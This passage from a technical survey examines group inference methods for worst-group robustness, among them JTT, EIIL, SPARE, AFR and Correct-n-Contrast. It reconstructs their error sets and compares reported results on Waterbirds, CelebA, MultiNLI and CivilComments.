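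| Corrupted photographs, first version | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted photographs, second version | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

Almost all the improvement depended on the loss function. The training curves may explain this, since a network with the log loss eventually classified about half of the minority digits correctly, while the GCE network stayed close to random guessing on them. The comparison shows that the reference model needs some limit, but not that GCE is a better limit than early stopping, because it does not include a log-loss model stopped at a good time.

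Later methods also use the GCE loss. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports better results from training several reference models with GCE than with the log loss. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses GCE to make the result depend less on the number of training iterations. According to that paper, a network trained in the ordinary way usually memorises the minority examples within a few epochs, and they stop standing out in its internal features.

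GCE also has a difficult setting, q. On the two-class version of Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues ran Learning from Failure with the default q = 0.7 and got 90.0% accuracy in testing but only 15.0% in training. The limit for a classifier that uses shape is 75%. The second model had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, which is right for 15% of the training digits and 90% of the test digits. With q close to zero, accuracy was 96.6% in training and 30.6% in testing.

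In the first of these runs, the reference model's errors were so consistently on digits with misleading colours that the second model's weighted training data contained the reverse correlation.

The best value of q also varies between datasets. When Liu and colleagues tuned Learning from Failure, they chose 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. At the last value, GCE is practically the log loss. GCE can make the stopping time less critical, but it requires choosing q.

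### Splits that do not depend on mistakes

*ProME* avoids the problem of an empty error set by ranking the examples. The network first trains with ERM for five epochs. The method then averages the network's feature vectors for each class to obtain a prototype, and gives each example a margin:

$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{y'})$$

where φ(x) is the example's feature vector, μ_y is the prototype of its own class and μ_{y'} is the prototype of the other. A low margin means that the example looks unusual for its class. The half of the training set with the lowest margins becomes one environment and the other half becomes the second. The same network then continues training across both, with penalties like those of IRM.

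A split at the median always produces two environments of equal size, even when the network makes no mistakes, but its precision is low. The lower half of the Waterbirds training set has about 2,400 images, so the 240 minority examples can make up at most 10% of it. *ProME* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for this split on the training set, where balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of minority and majority examples that fall in the expected half. This implies that the lower half contained roughly 95% of the minority examples, along with about nine majority examples for each minority one.

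The paper also tests whether it helps to take the margins from the network that will continue training. Taking them from a separate, frozen network lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.9% to 69.0%. Refitting the last layer on group-labelled validation images nearly removed this difference, with the two versions reaching 90.3% and 90.6%. Ranking by loss instead of margin gave 81.2% before refitting and 91.6% after.

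This experiment does not establish when to take the environments from the reference model. The sensitivity tests on Waterbirds varied the penalty strength, a scaling factor and the frequency of prototype updates, but not the length of the first phase. The method also has a version that recalculates the environments during training. Liu and colleagues' results with repeated updates are a reason to be cautious about this version, although a median split cannot run out of examples as an error set can.

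Kumar (2026) challenges early stopping more directly in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, taking the signal from a fully trained network. The idea is that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but fits minority examples individually, so its predictions on minority examples are fragile. Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

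This test flagged 462 images, of which 169 were minority examples (70.4% recall, 36.6% precision). Kumar then trained a new model with equal total weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups set the weights. This shows that minority examples can still be identified long after the training errors have disappeared.

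The evidence so far comes from only one dataset, one random seed and one blur size. There may also be an explanation other than fragile memorisation. Blurring removes fine details of the bird but leaves most of a sea or forest recognisable, so even a network that had properly learned to recognise birds might rely on the background when the image is blurred. The test would then work on Waterbirds because the spurious feature is coarser than the core feature. If the spurious feature were a small one, such as a watermark, the same blur could erase it and leave the correct prediction unchanged.

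## What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues had human group labels for the training images, so they could check which groups JTT's error sets came from. For each dataset, they took the group with the lowest test accuracy under ERM and measured the error set's precision and recall for that group. The last column of the table, the error set's share of the training data, can be calculated from the other three as recall times the group's share, divided by precision.

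| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

On all four datasets, the worst group is 2 to 16 times as common in the error set as in the training data. The result for MultiNLI is weak. Its error set contains 67.1% of the worst group, only about twice the 30% expected from a random 30% of the data, and has about 44 other examples for each one from the worst group.

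These figures cover only one group per dataset, so the rest of an error set could still consist of other minority examples. Checking this requires the enrichment of every group, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data.

### Reconstructing the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues published enrichment figures instead of counts, but the counts can be worked out. The error set contains 87.5% of the 56 images in the worst group, waterbirds on land, which is 49 images. Those 49 make up 19.1% of the error set, so the whole set has about 257 images. Waterbirds on water make up 22.0% of the training data and have an enrichment of 2.40, so they account for about 53% of the error set, or 136 images. The same calculation gives the counts for the other two groups. The published figures are rounded, so these counts are estimates.

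| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |

Ideally, the error set would contain exactly the 240 minority images. The actual error set has 257 images, but 140 of them come from the majority groups. It is missing 123 minority images, nearly all of them landbirds on water.

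The reference model relied on the background. It misclassified 37% of landbirds on water but almost none on land, and 87.5% of waterbirds on land but 13% on water. When the four combinations of bird and background are weighted equally, it predicted "waterbird" 56 percentage points more often on water than on land, but 31 points more often for waterbirds than for landbirds. Its predictions therefore depended more on the background than on the bird, at least on its training images.

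But the early model was also biased towards answering "landbird". Waterbirds make up 72% of the error set but only 23% of the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label imbalance caused the errors on waterbirds pictured on water, since the backgrounds in those images aren't misleading. The nearly linear model of early training predicts the same pattern when most of the images show landbirds.

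The four-group variant divides the error set by label, and the two parts differ greatly. Of the 72 misclassified landbirds, 94% are minority images (landbirds on water), but these are only 37% of all the landbirds on water. Of the 185 misclassified waterbirds, only 26% are minority images (waterbirds on land), but these are 87.5% of all the waterbirds on land. The split also violates one of the conditions in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, that the classes occur in the same proportions in every part.

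### Why the extra waterbirds help

When Liu and colleagues removed the 136 waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely fell, to 86.0%. The number of images from each group therefore seems to matter much more than which images they are.

Another experiment gave extra weight to exactly the true minority images, which are the images a perfect error set would contain. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, where JTT reached 81.1%.

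The weights can explain this because JTT repeated each image in the Waterbirds error set 100 times, which changes how often each background appears with each label. The table uses the reconstructed counts and assumes a factor of 100 in the last three rows.

| Images with extra weight | Waterbirds as a share of land images | Waterbirds as a share of water images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
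| None (ERM) | 2% | 85% | 72.6% |
| JTT's error set | 56% | 68% | 86.7% |
| Error set without waterbirds on water | 56% | 13% | 80.7% |
| All true minority images | 62% | 5% | 75.9% |

When JTT upweights its own error set, the background predicts very little about the label. Removing the waterbirds on water from that set reverses the correlation, so a water background becomes evidence for a landbird. A perfect error set reverses it even more strongly. A smaller upweighting factor would not fully solve this, because balancing the land images requires a factor of about 62 and balancing the water images requires about 6. Liu and colleagues caution that their removal experiments kept a factor tuned for the full error set.

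A further experiment is consistent with this explanation. Replacing the majority images in the error set with random majority images significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. About 77% of majority images are landbirds on land, so this swap would have removed most of the waterbirds on water. Replacing the minority images with random minority images lowered accuracy only slightly.

JTT's success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence for premise 3. JTT gives every image in the error set the same weight, so it needs a set with a mix of groups for which one weight works well. A set can have such a mix even if it misses half the minority images. A method that gives each inferred group its own weight would depend more on whether the groups are correct.

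### Error sets that mostly follow the class

The label has an even stronger influence on CelebA. Han and Zou, in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, list the sizes of its four training groups. Combined with the enrichment figures, these imply an error set of about 14,000 images, of which roughly 10,700 show blond women, a majority group. Blond men make up only 9% of the error set, although the reference model misclassified nearly all of them. (The enrichment figures for the two non-blond groups may be the wrong way round. The higher one belongs to men, on whom ERM is more accurate, but this does not affect the blond groups.)

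On CivilComments, the reference model makes almost the same errors as a model that calls every comment non-toxic, so the error set nearly separates toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Enrichment is about 8.5 for toxic comments, whichever identity they mention, and at most 0.09 for any group of non-toxic comments. This implies that the reference model misclassified about 95% of the toxic comments in every identity group and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones.

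On this dataset, Creager and colleagues ended up with a constant reference model, whose errors split the comments exactly by class label. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 8.2 points below that of GroupDRO with human labels for whether a comment mentions an identity. GroupDRO with the class-label split recovered 5.4 of those points, so most of the available improvement required no information about identities.

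MultiNLI is a useful contrast because its three classes are about the same size. Each group's error rate is roughly its enrichment figure multiplied by the error set's share of the data.

| Label | Misclassified, with negation | Misclassified, without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6% | 41% |
| Neutral | 67% | 33% |
| Entailment | 35% | 22% |

The model makes fewer errors on sentences with negation when the label is contradiction and more when the label is something else, as expected if it associates negation with contradiction. But it also makes many mistakes on sentences without negation, probably because the task is hard, so the error set contains many examples that have little to do with the spurious feature.

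JTT improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 4.7 points on MultiNLI, 11.9 on CivilComments, 14.1 on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA. MultiNLI, where the gain was smallest, is the only one of the four datasets with balanced classes. This is consistent with much of JTT's benefit coming from correcting class imbalance, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

### Wrong labels and damaged images

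A reference model also misclassifies images that have the wrong label or are too damaged to recognise. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* that these images and minority examples both have a high loss, but a training method should give the minority examples more weight and discard the mislabelled or damaged images.

Even a little label noise can outnumber the correctly labelled images in a small group. Suppose 2% of the Waterbirds labels are flipped at random and the reference model uses only the background. About 70 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", and all of them would enter the error set. Of the 56 real waterbirds on land, 55 would keep the right label, so most of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would really show landbirds. Human background labels would not prevent this, because the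 mislabelled images do have land backgrounds.

The effect of labelling mistakes on the error set depends on whether they occur before or after the spurious feature is determined. In Colored MNIST, the colours are assigned using the labels after random flips, so wrong labels are equally common inside and outside the error set of a colour-based model. The same should apply to any mistakes in the Waterbirds species list, since the backgrounds are chosen using the assigned label. Good results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence of how error splitting handles labelling mistakes in ordinary photographs, where a landbird usually appears on land whatever label an annotator gives it.

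Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to remove such examples before JTT gives them extra weight. For each example, they took the feature vector x from the layer before the output and measured its distance from the average of its class:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(x-\mu_y)}$$

where μ_y is the average feature vector of class y and Σ_y is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within the class. A large distance marks the example as an outlier. They removed 1,821 outliers from the error set for MultiNLI and 2,077 from the one for FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model must check against written evidence.

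Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3% on MultiNLI but did not improve on FEVER (50.5% before and 50.2% after). A manual check of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset found annotation errors in 24 of the FEVER outliers and one of the other FEVER examples. In MultiNLI, 10 outliers and 4 other examples had errors. The distance helps find wrong labels, but at least three quarters of the outliers checked in each dataset were labeled correctly.

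It is also unclear why accuracy rose on MultiNLI. The outlier filter removed less than 1% of the examples in the group that improved, neutral sentences with negation. Most of the examples it removed were labeled "entailment". On FEVER, most were labeled "supports", the worst group's label, so the filter may have discarded some examples that JTT needed.

Zeng and colleagues separate outliers from minority groups by clustering gradients. For a logistic regression model with inputs x, the gradient of the loss on one example is

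$$(p - y)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where p is the predicted probability of class 1. Confident correct predictions have p close to y, so their gradients shrink towards zero and form one cluster. Misclassified examples keep nearly the full length of x. Those from a common minority group tend to lie together, while outliers tend to be isolated.

The paper that introduced GRASP compared inferred groups with the true ones on Waterbirds, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GRASP scored 0.75 and EIIL scored 0.01. EIIL may score lower partly because it infers two environments while Waterbirds has four groups, but even a perfect division into majority and minority images would score about 0.26. A more likely reason is that EIIL's objective hardly depends on where the confident correct predictions go, so its search can leave many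 of them with the errors.

However, the better groups did not produce a better classifier. When settings were chosen without human group labels, GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 68.5% with GRASP's groups and 69.2% with EIIL's, compared with 60.8% for ERM. By contrast, Han and Zou report that more accurate groups gave higher worst-group accuracy for their own method under four kinds of robust training.

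Zeng and colleagues also flipped 2% of the Waterbirds labels and blurred or changed the colours of another 3% of the images. ERM fell to 52.5%, but EIIL with GroupDRO reached 70.6%, so this amount of corruption did not harm EIIL. Heavier noise in the minority groups could be more serious. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* introduces a test in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and the other labels are unchanged.

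Trusted group labels can help separate correctly labelled minority examples from mislabelled ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) adjusts the weights of training examples using a separate set with human group labels. Most correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority ones, while almost all mislabelled examples received a weight close to zero. But this method requires group labels, which error splitting is meant to avoid.

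### Clustering the outputs within each class

The reference model correctly classified all 116 landbirds on water that JTT's error set misses, but it may have been less confident about them than about landbirds on land. Yang and colleagues designed SPARE to use such differences, which their theory of early training predicts.

1. Train a network with ERM for a short time, usually one or two epochs if it starts from pretrained weights.
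2. Take the examples of one class and cluster them by the network's outputs. The number of clusters comes from the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Continue training, drawing each example with a probability proportional to 1/|V|^r, where |V| is the size of its cluster and r is 1, 2 or 3.

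With r = 1, every cluster in a class has the same total chance of selection, so small clusters count as much as large ones. Clustering within each class also prevents the result from becoming a split by class label.

Yang and colleagues found that JTT and EIIL left many minority examples in the inferred majority, while SPARE left fewer. The reconstruction for JTT is consistent with this, with 123 of the 240 minority images outside the error set. Their comparison somewhat favours SPARE, because they chose its clustering epoch to maximise recall on a group-labelled validation set but tuned JTT for the accuracy of the final model. The removal experiments show that maximising accuracy can require a different error set from maximising recall.

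The training methods that JTT and EIIL use were also tested with SPARE's groups. On Waterbirds, JTT's method, which repeats examples, reached 86.2% with SPARE's groups and 83.1% with its own, but the standard deviations were about 3.5 points. GroupDRO, which EIIL uses, reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups and 83.5% with EIIL's.

Yang and colleagues set r to 3 for Waterbirds, which raises doubts about how closely the clusters match the true groups. If the landbird clusters had matched them exactly, training would have drawn landbirds on water about 360 times as often as landbirds on land. The clusters were probably much closer in size than the true groups, which would mean that the smaller cluster contained many majority images. This is hard to reconcile with their report that it contained few.

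### Restricted ImageNet

Yang and colleagues then tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset with no known spurious feature. It combines ImageNet categories into nine broad classes of animal, such as dog, frog and insect. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and looked at its clusters after a few epochs. In one cluster of insects, most were on green leaves, and the network often mistook frogs for insects. They labelled the backgrounds of the frog and insect images by hand and used these labels to compare the methods.

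| Method | Minority recall | Average accuracy | Minority insects | Minority frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 96.0% | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 93.1% | 88.3% | 69.2% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 92.8% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 92.3% |

EIIL and JTT both found most of the minority examples, but EIIL was less accurate than ERM on both minority groups, and JTT was less accurate than ERM on the minority insects. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight on misclassified images, which in a realistic dataset are often outliers or mislabeled.

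Class sizes probably contributed as well. EIIL's second environment contained only misclassified images, including 6,012 of the 6,500 cats but only 3,495 of the 147,873 dogs. At that stage the reference model classified about 3% of the cats correctly, presumably because dogs were far more common. When nearly a whole class is in the error set, an image's presence there is almost no evidence about its background.

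SPARE's clusters are also related to the model's errors. In every class, the network correctly classified at least 99% of the images in one cluster, so nearly all its mistakes were in the other. The second cluster also contained images it had classified correctly, including 64% of those in the dog class. For insects, the second cluster had 7,026 images, compared with 4,888 in EIIL's second environment. A larger set tends to have higher recall, so the table's figures alone do not show that SPARE separates the groups more precisely.

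The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. All the frog results are multiples of 1/26, so the minority test group may contain as few as 26 images. In that case, SPARE's improvement of 11.5 points over ERM amounts to three more images classified correctly. The choice of groups also favoured SPARE, because the researchers had found the green leaves using SPARE's own clusters.

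## Training a robust model on the inferred groups

After the reference model splits the training set, the next step is to use the split to train a second model that ignores the background. This can fail even when the split is perfect. If the reference model relies only on the background, its error set contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the background still perfectly predicts the label within that set, but in reverse. A second model that learns mostly from this set could come to rely on the reversed association.

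### A fixed weight on the errors

JTT multiplies the loss on every example in the error set E by the same factor. The objective that Liu and colleagues minimise is a weighted sum of the losses on the n training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where the weight w_i is λ_up if example i is in the error set and 1 if it is not.

With λ_up = 1, this training is the same as ERM. With λ_up = 100, the value used for Waterbirds, the error set's 257 or so images made up roughly 85% of each epoch.

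The probabilities in Colored MNIST are known, so we can calculate how large the factor can be before the shortcut reverses. Suppose the reference model uses only colour, so the error set contains every digit whose colour is misleading.

1. When shape and colour suggest the same label, both are right for 63.75% of all digits and both are wrong for 3.75%. The digits on which both are wrong are in the error set and count λ_up times. The best classifier therefore accepts the suggested label only if λ_up is below 63.75/3.75 = 17.
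2. When they conflict, shape is right for 11.25% of all digits and colour for 21.25%. Here the digits on which shape is right are in the error set, so the best classifier follows shape if λ_up is above 21.25/11.25, or about 1.9.

| Factor | Shape and colour agree | Shape and colour conflict | Resulting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | Follows both | Follows colour | Colour |
| 1.9 to 17 | Follows both | Follows shape | Shape |
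| Above 17 | Contradicts both | Follows shape | Opposite of colour |

The anti-colour classifier that Creager and colleagues obtained with Learning from Failure belongs in the last row. The method weights each example using the losses of its two models. With the default setting of q = 0.7, a colour-only reference model would end up giving odds of about 325 to 1 in favour of the label that colour suggests. If the second model is still guessing evenly, a digit with a misleading colour gets about 200 times the weight of a digit whose colour suggests the right label. As the second model learns the reverse rule, its loss falls on the misleading digits and rises on the rest, which increases the ratio further.

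A large factor is less risky on Waterbirds because its labels are mostly accurate. A classifier that recognised every bird would have almost no error at any weight, so a large factor never makes the reversed background a better rule than the bird itself. It can still make the reversed background easier to learn, as probably happened when Liu and colleagues gave the extra weight to exactly the true minority images.

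### GroupDRO and IRM on the same split

EIIL passes the two parts of the split to GroupDRO or IRM as environments. GroupDRO gives some protection against reversal because it shifts weight to the environment with the higher loss. An anti-colour classifier would have a low loss on the error set and a very high one on the remaining digits, so the remaining digits would gain weight. If the two environments had equal weight, each error would count about 5.7 times (85/15) as much as each remaining digit. With that weighting, the odds favour shape 3 to 1 whether or not colour agrees with it, so colour adds no information.

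IRM excludes the reversed shortcut because its invariance constraint rules out using colour in either direction. Red digits have label 0 inside the error set and label 1 outside it, so no colour rule holds in both environments. The constraint only requires the two environments to differ, while a reweighting method also needs them to be weighted correctly. The protection is weaker in practice because IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty of limited strength.

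Creager and colleagues used IRM on Colored MNIST and the census data but GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments, so their photograph results do not test the invariance penalty. Predictive Group Invariance provides a rough test. It infers environments with an objective like EIIL's, then penalises differences between its predictions for examples of the same class in different environments. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) compared it with EIIL followed by GroupDRO. Predictive Group Invariance had higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds (79.5% against 77.2%) and CelebA (85.3% against 81.7%). But when Yang and colleagues compared the two on Waterbirds, EIIL was ahead, with 83.5% against the same 79.5%. The advantage of invariance in the calculation has therefore not appeared consistently on photographs.

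### Comparing images across the split

Zhang and colleagues' method, Correct-n-Contrast, changes the network's internal features directly. It trains a regularised reference model and then builds each batch around one image, called the anchor.

1. It selects images of the anchor's class for which the reference model made a different prediction. These are the positives.
2. It selects images of other classes for which the reference model made the same prediction as for the anchor. These are the negatives.
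3. It trains the network to give the anchor and the positives similar features, and the anchor and the negatives different ones.

If the anchor is a waterbird on water and the reference model uses only the background, the positives are waterbirds on land and the negatives are landbirds on water. The positives share only the type of bird with the anchor, so the network has to use the bird to place them closer to the anchor than the negatives, which share its background. In a two-class problem, the positives and negatives of a correctly classified anchor are always misclassified, and those of a misclassified anchor are always correctly classified.

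Writing z for the anchor's feature vector, z⁺ for those of the positives and z⁻ for those of the negatives, the contrastive loss averages the following quantity over the positives m:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^{\top} z_m^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(z^{\top} z_{m'}^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{n} \exp(z^{\top} z_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

The vectors have length 1, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The full objective is a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

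Zhang and colleagues also prove that, within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the features of different groups, plus a sampling term. This gives a reason to bring the groups' features closer together. However, the sampling term is large for small groups, so the theorem guarantees little on Waterbirds. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the term is 0.73 times the highest possible loss at 95% confidence.

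Correct-n-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds. When Zhang and colleagues chose the positives and negatives by class alone, ignoring the reference model's predictions, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, about the same as the 62.6% they measured for ERM. Contrastive training therefore improved worst-group accuracy only when it used those predictions.

They also tested how much errors in the reference predictions matter, using a five-class Colored MNIST. They used the true colours as the reference predictions, then replaced 25% of them at random. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% to 43.6%, while Correct-n-Contrast's fell less, from 80.6% to 53.2%.

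On Waterbirds, the reference model's predictions reportedly matched the background 94.7% of the time. If this was measured on the training images, it is weak evidence that the model had learned the background, because a perfect bird classifier would match the background in 95.0% of them.

### Refitting the last layer

Since an ordinary network often learns the bird but gives it too little weight, a second stage can leave most of the network alone. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM to convergence on 80% of the training set. They then refit only its last layer on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

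$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\,\hat{p}_i)$$

where p̂_i is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, β corrects for the size of the class and γ controls the extra weight on poor predictions. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the original one.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains the reference model fully instead of stopping it early. The model still makes mistakes on the held-out 20% of the data, which it never trained on, even after it fits its own training data perfectly. AFR gives each held-out example a weight that falls gradually as the model's confidence in the correct class rises, rather than splitting the examples into errors and non-errors. These weights stay fixed while the last layer trains. With γ = 4.4, a confident mistake has about 81 times the weight of a confident correct prediction in the same class, similar to JTT's factor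 of 100. Each of the four Waterbirds groups then has between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although the smallest makes up only 1.2% of the images.

AFR reached 90.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, even though a random fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. It added an average of 6% to ordinary training time, compared with 205% for JTT and 550% for Correct-n-Contrast.

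On CelebA, however, AFR reached only 82.0%, close to JTT's 81.1% and well below Correct-n-Contrast's 88.8%. The network does badly on both blond men and blond women, and there are about 14 times as many blond women. Any weight based only on the label and the prediction is the same for a man and a woman with the same hair colour and predicted probability. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weighting function that best balanced the groups, and it could not balance them either. Refitting the last layer with weights based on the true group sizes reached about 86%.

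JTT has the same problem. Its CelebA error set contains about eight blond women for each blond man, and upweighting the whole set by a single factor doesn't change that ratio.

### The original results and their baselines

In 2021, Liu and colleagues (JTT) and Creager and colleagues (EIIL) both compared their methods with ERM and with GroupDRO using true group labels, but their Waterbirds baselines differed. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for GroupDRO in the JTT paper, and 60.3% and 84.6% in the EIIL paper.

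Liu and colleagues used group-labelled validation images to tune ERM and JTT separately, including when to stop training. They copied the GroupDRO result from Sagawa and colleagues, whose version included an adjustment that pushes the training loss lower on smaller groups. Creager and colleagues took their ERM and GroupDRO settings from Sagawa and colleagues but trained for 300 epochs without early stopping, to avoid further influence from the validation data. They also rebuilt the dataset, and note that random choices may have made their version slightly different from the original.

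Early stopping probably explains much of the difference between the ERM results, because a network trained for 300 epochs has time to memorise the minority images. The gap between ERM and GroupDRO also differs in size, but JTT and EIIL each closed about three quarters of it (14.1 of 18.8 points for JTT and 18.4 of 24.3 for EIIL).

Reported results vary further in later papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes benchmark results of 69.1% for ERM and only 78.6% for GroupDRO with true labels.

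| Waterbirds results in | ERM | JTT | EIIL | Correct-n-Contrast | GroupDRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | – | – | 91.4% |
| Creager and colleagues | 60.3% | – | 78.7% | – | 84.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | – | – | – | 78.6% |

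The GroupDRO figures vary by almost 13 points, although the method and the group labels are nominally the same. JTT's original result is higher than two of them. Comparing a new method with numbers copied from another paper can therefore show a gain, or hide one, for reasons unrelated to the method. The rows also aren't fully independent, since some figures in the fourth row exactly match those in the third.

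### Keeping the error set fixed

JTT computes the error set once. Liu and colleagues also tried updating it repeatedly during training. Updating every 50 epochs gave slightly higher accuracy than never updating, so the experiment is evidence against frequent updates but not against infrequent ones.

CVaR DRO minimises the average loss of the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. It selects those examples again at every step, which makes it an extreme case of updating the selection during training. Like JTT, it concentrates on hard examples, and it needs neither group labels nor a reference model. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, only 3.3 points above ERM, and 64.4% on CelebA, 16.7 points below JTT.

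To see why, Liu and colleagues tracked which images the method selected. On Waterbirds, the best value of α was 0.2, which selects about 959 images, nearly four times as many as in JTT's error set. The share of all waterbirds on land that the method selected rose and fell during training, sometimes falling to 20%, while JTT's fixed set always contained 87.5% of them. This is probably because the model soon fits the images with extra weight, as it does in JTT with frequent updates.

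On CelebA, the set selected by CVaR DRO was too small. The best α was 0.00852, the share of the smallest group, and the set contained only 13% of the blond men, compared with almost 95% for JTT's set. CVaR DRO also ignores every example outside its set, whereas JTT still trains on them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the set fixed. The JTT experiment with different update intervals isolates this effect better.

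### Better groups or better training

Methods that infer groups differently usually also train on them differently, so their final accuracy does not show which change helped. Yang and colleagues partly separated the effects of inference and training by using SPARE's groups with three different second-stage training methods. The table shows their results for these and for the original combinations of inference and training, all on Waterbirds.

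| Source of the groups | JTT's repetition | GroupDRO | SPARE's sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT's error set | 83.1% | – | – |
| EIIL's environments | – | 83.5% | – |
| SPARE's clusters | 86.2% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Human labels | – | 89.9% | – |

Replacing the original groups with SPARE's clusters raised accuracy by 4.1 points for GroupDRO and by 3.1 points for JTT's method. The 3.1-point gain is smaller than that method's standard deviation across runs. Changing the second stage while keeping SPARE's clusters changed accuracy by up to 5.4 points, so the second stage mattered at least as much as the groups.

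SPARE's 91.6% also exceeds the 86.3% that Yang and colleagues obtained by balancing the true groups. The advantage must come from how SPARE trains rather than from more accurate groups, because human labels on Waterbirds are exact. Perhaps SPARE does better because its sampling favours small clusters more strongly than balancing would.

A fixed weight also causes problems when the data contain two shortcuts. The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars. Both the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, are correlated with the label. Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when one or both cues are misleading.

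| Method | Stopping epoch of the reference model | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE | 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

With JTT and EIIL, training the reference model for one more epoch made the final model rely less on the object but more on the background. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the error sets. A small set needs a heavy weight to counter one cue, and that weight also strengthens any correlation between the other cue and the class within the set.

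### Training on a selected tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use a reference model to choose which images to keep, and then train an ordinary classifier on those alone.

1. Train a biased model f_s. After each epoch, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, so that the model relies increasingly on the easy cue.
2. Freeze f_s and train a second model f_c with the loss ℓ(y, f_c(x) + log f_s(x)), where f_s gives probabilities and f_c gives scores.
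3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two models. The result is one difficulty score for the spurious feature and one for the core feature.
4. Cluster the examples by their losses under f_s, and keep those in the high-loss cluster, up to the chosen limit.
5. Fill any remaining places from the other cluster, drawing equally from each level of core difficulty.

The loss in the second step trains f_c to correct the predictions of f_s. If f_s gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined prediction is already right and f_c has little to learn, but if f_s gives it only 0.05, f_c must favour the correct label by log 19, or about 2.9, to bring the combined prediction to even odds. However, if the first step makes f_s more confident than the background justifies, f_c may have to learn some of the reversed shortcut to compensate.

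The final classifier used 10% of the Waterbirds training set, or about 479 images, selected without group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the images.

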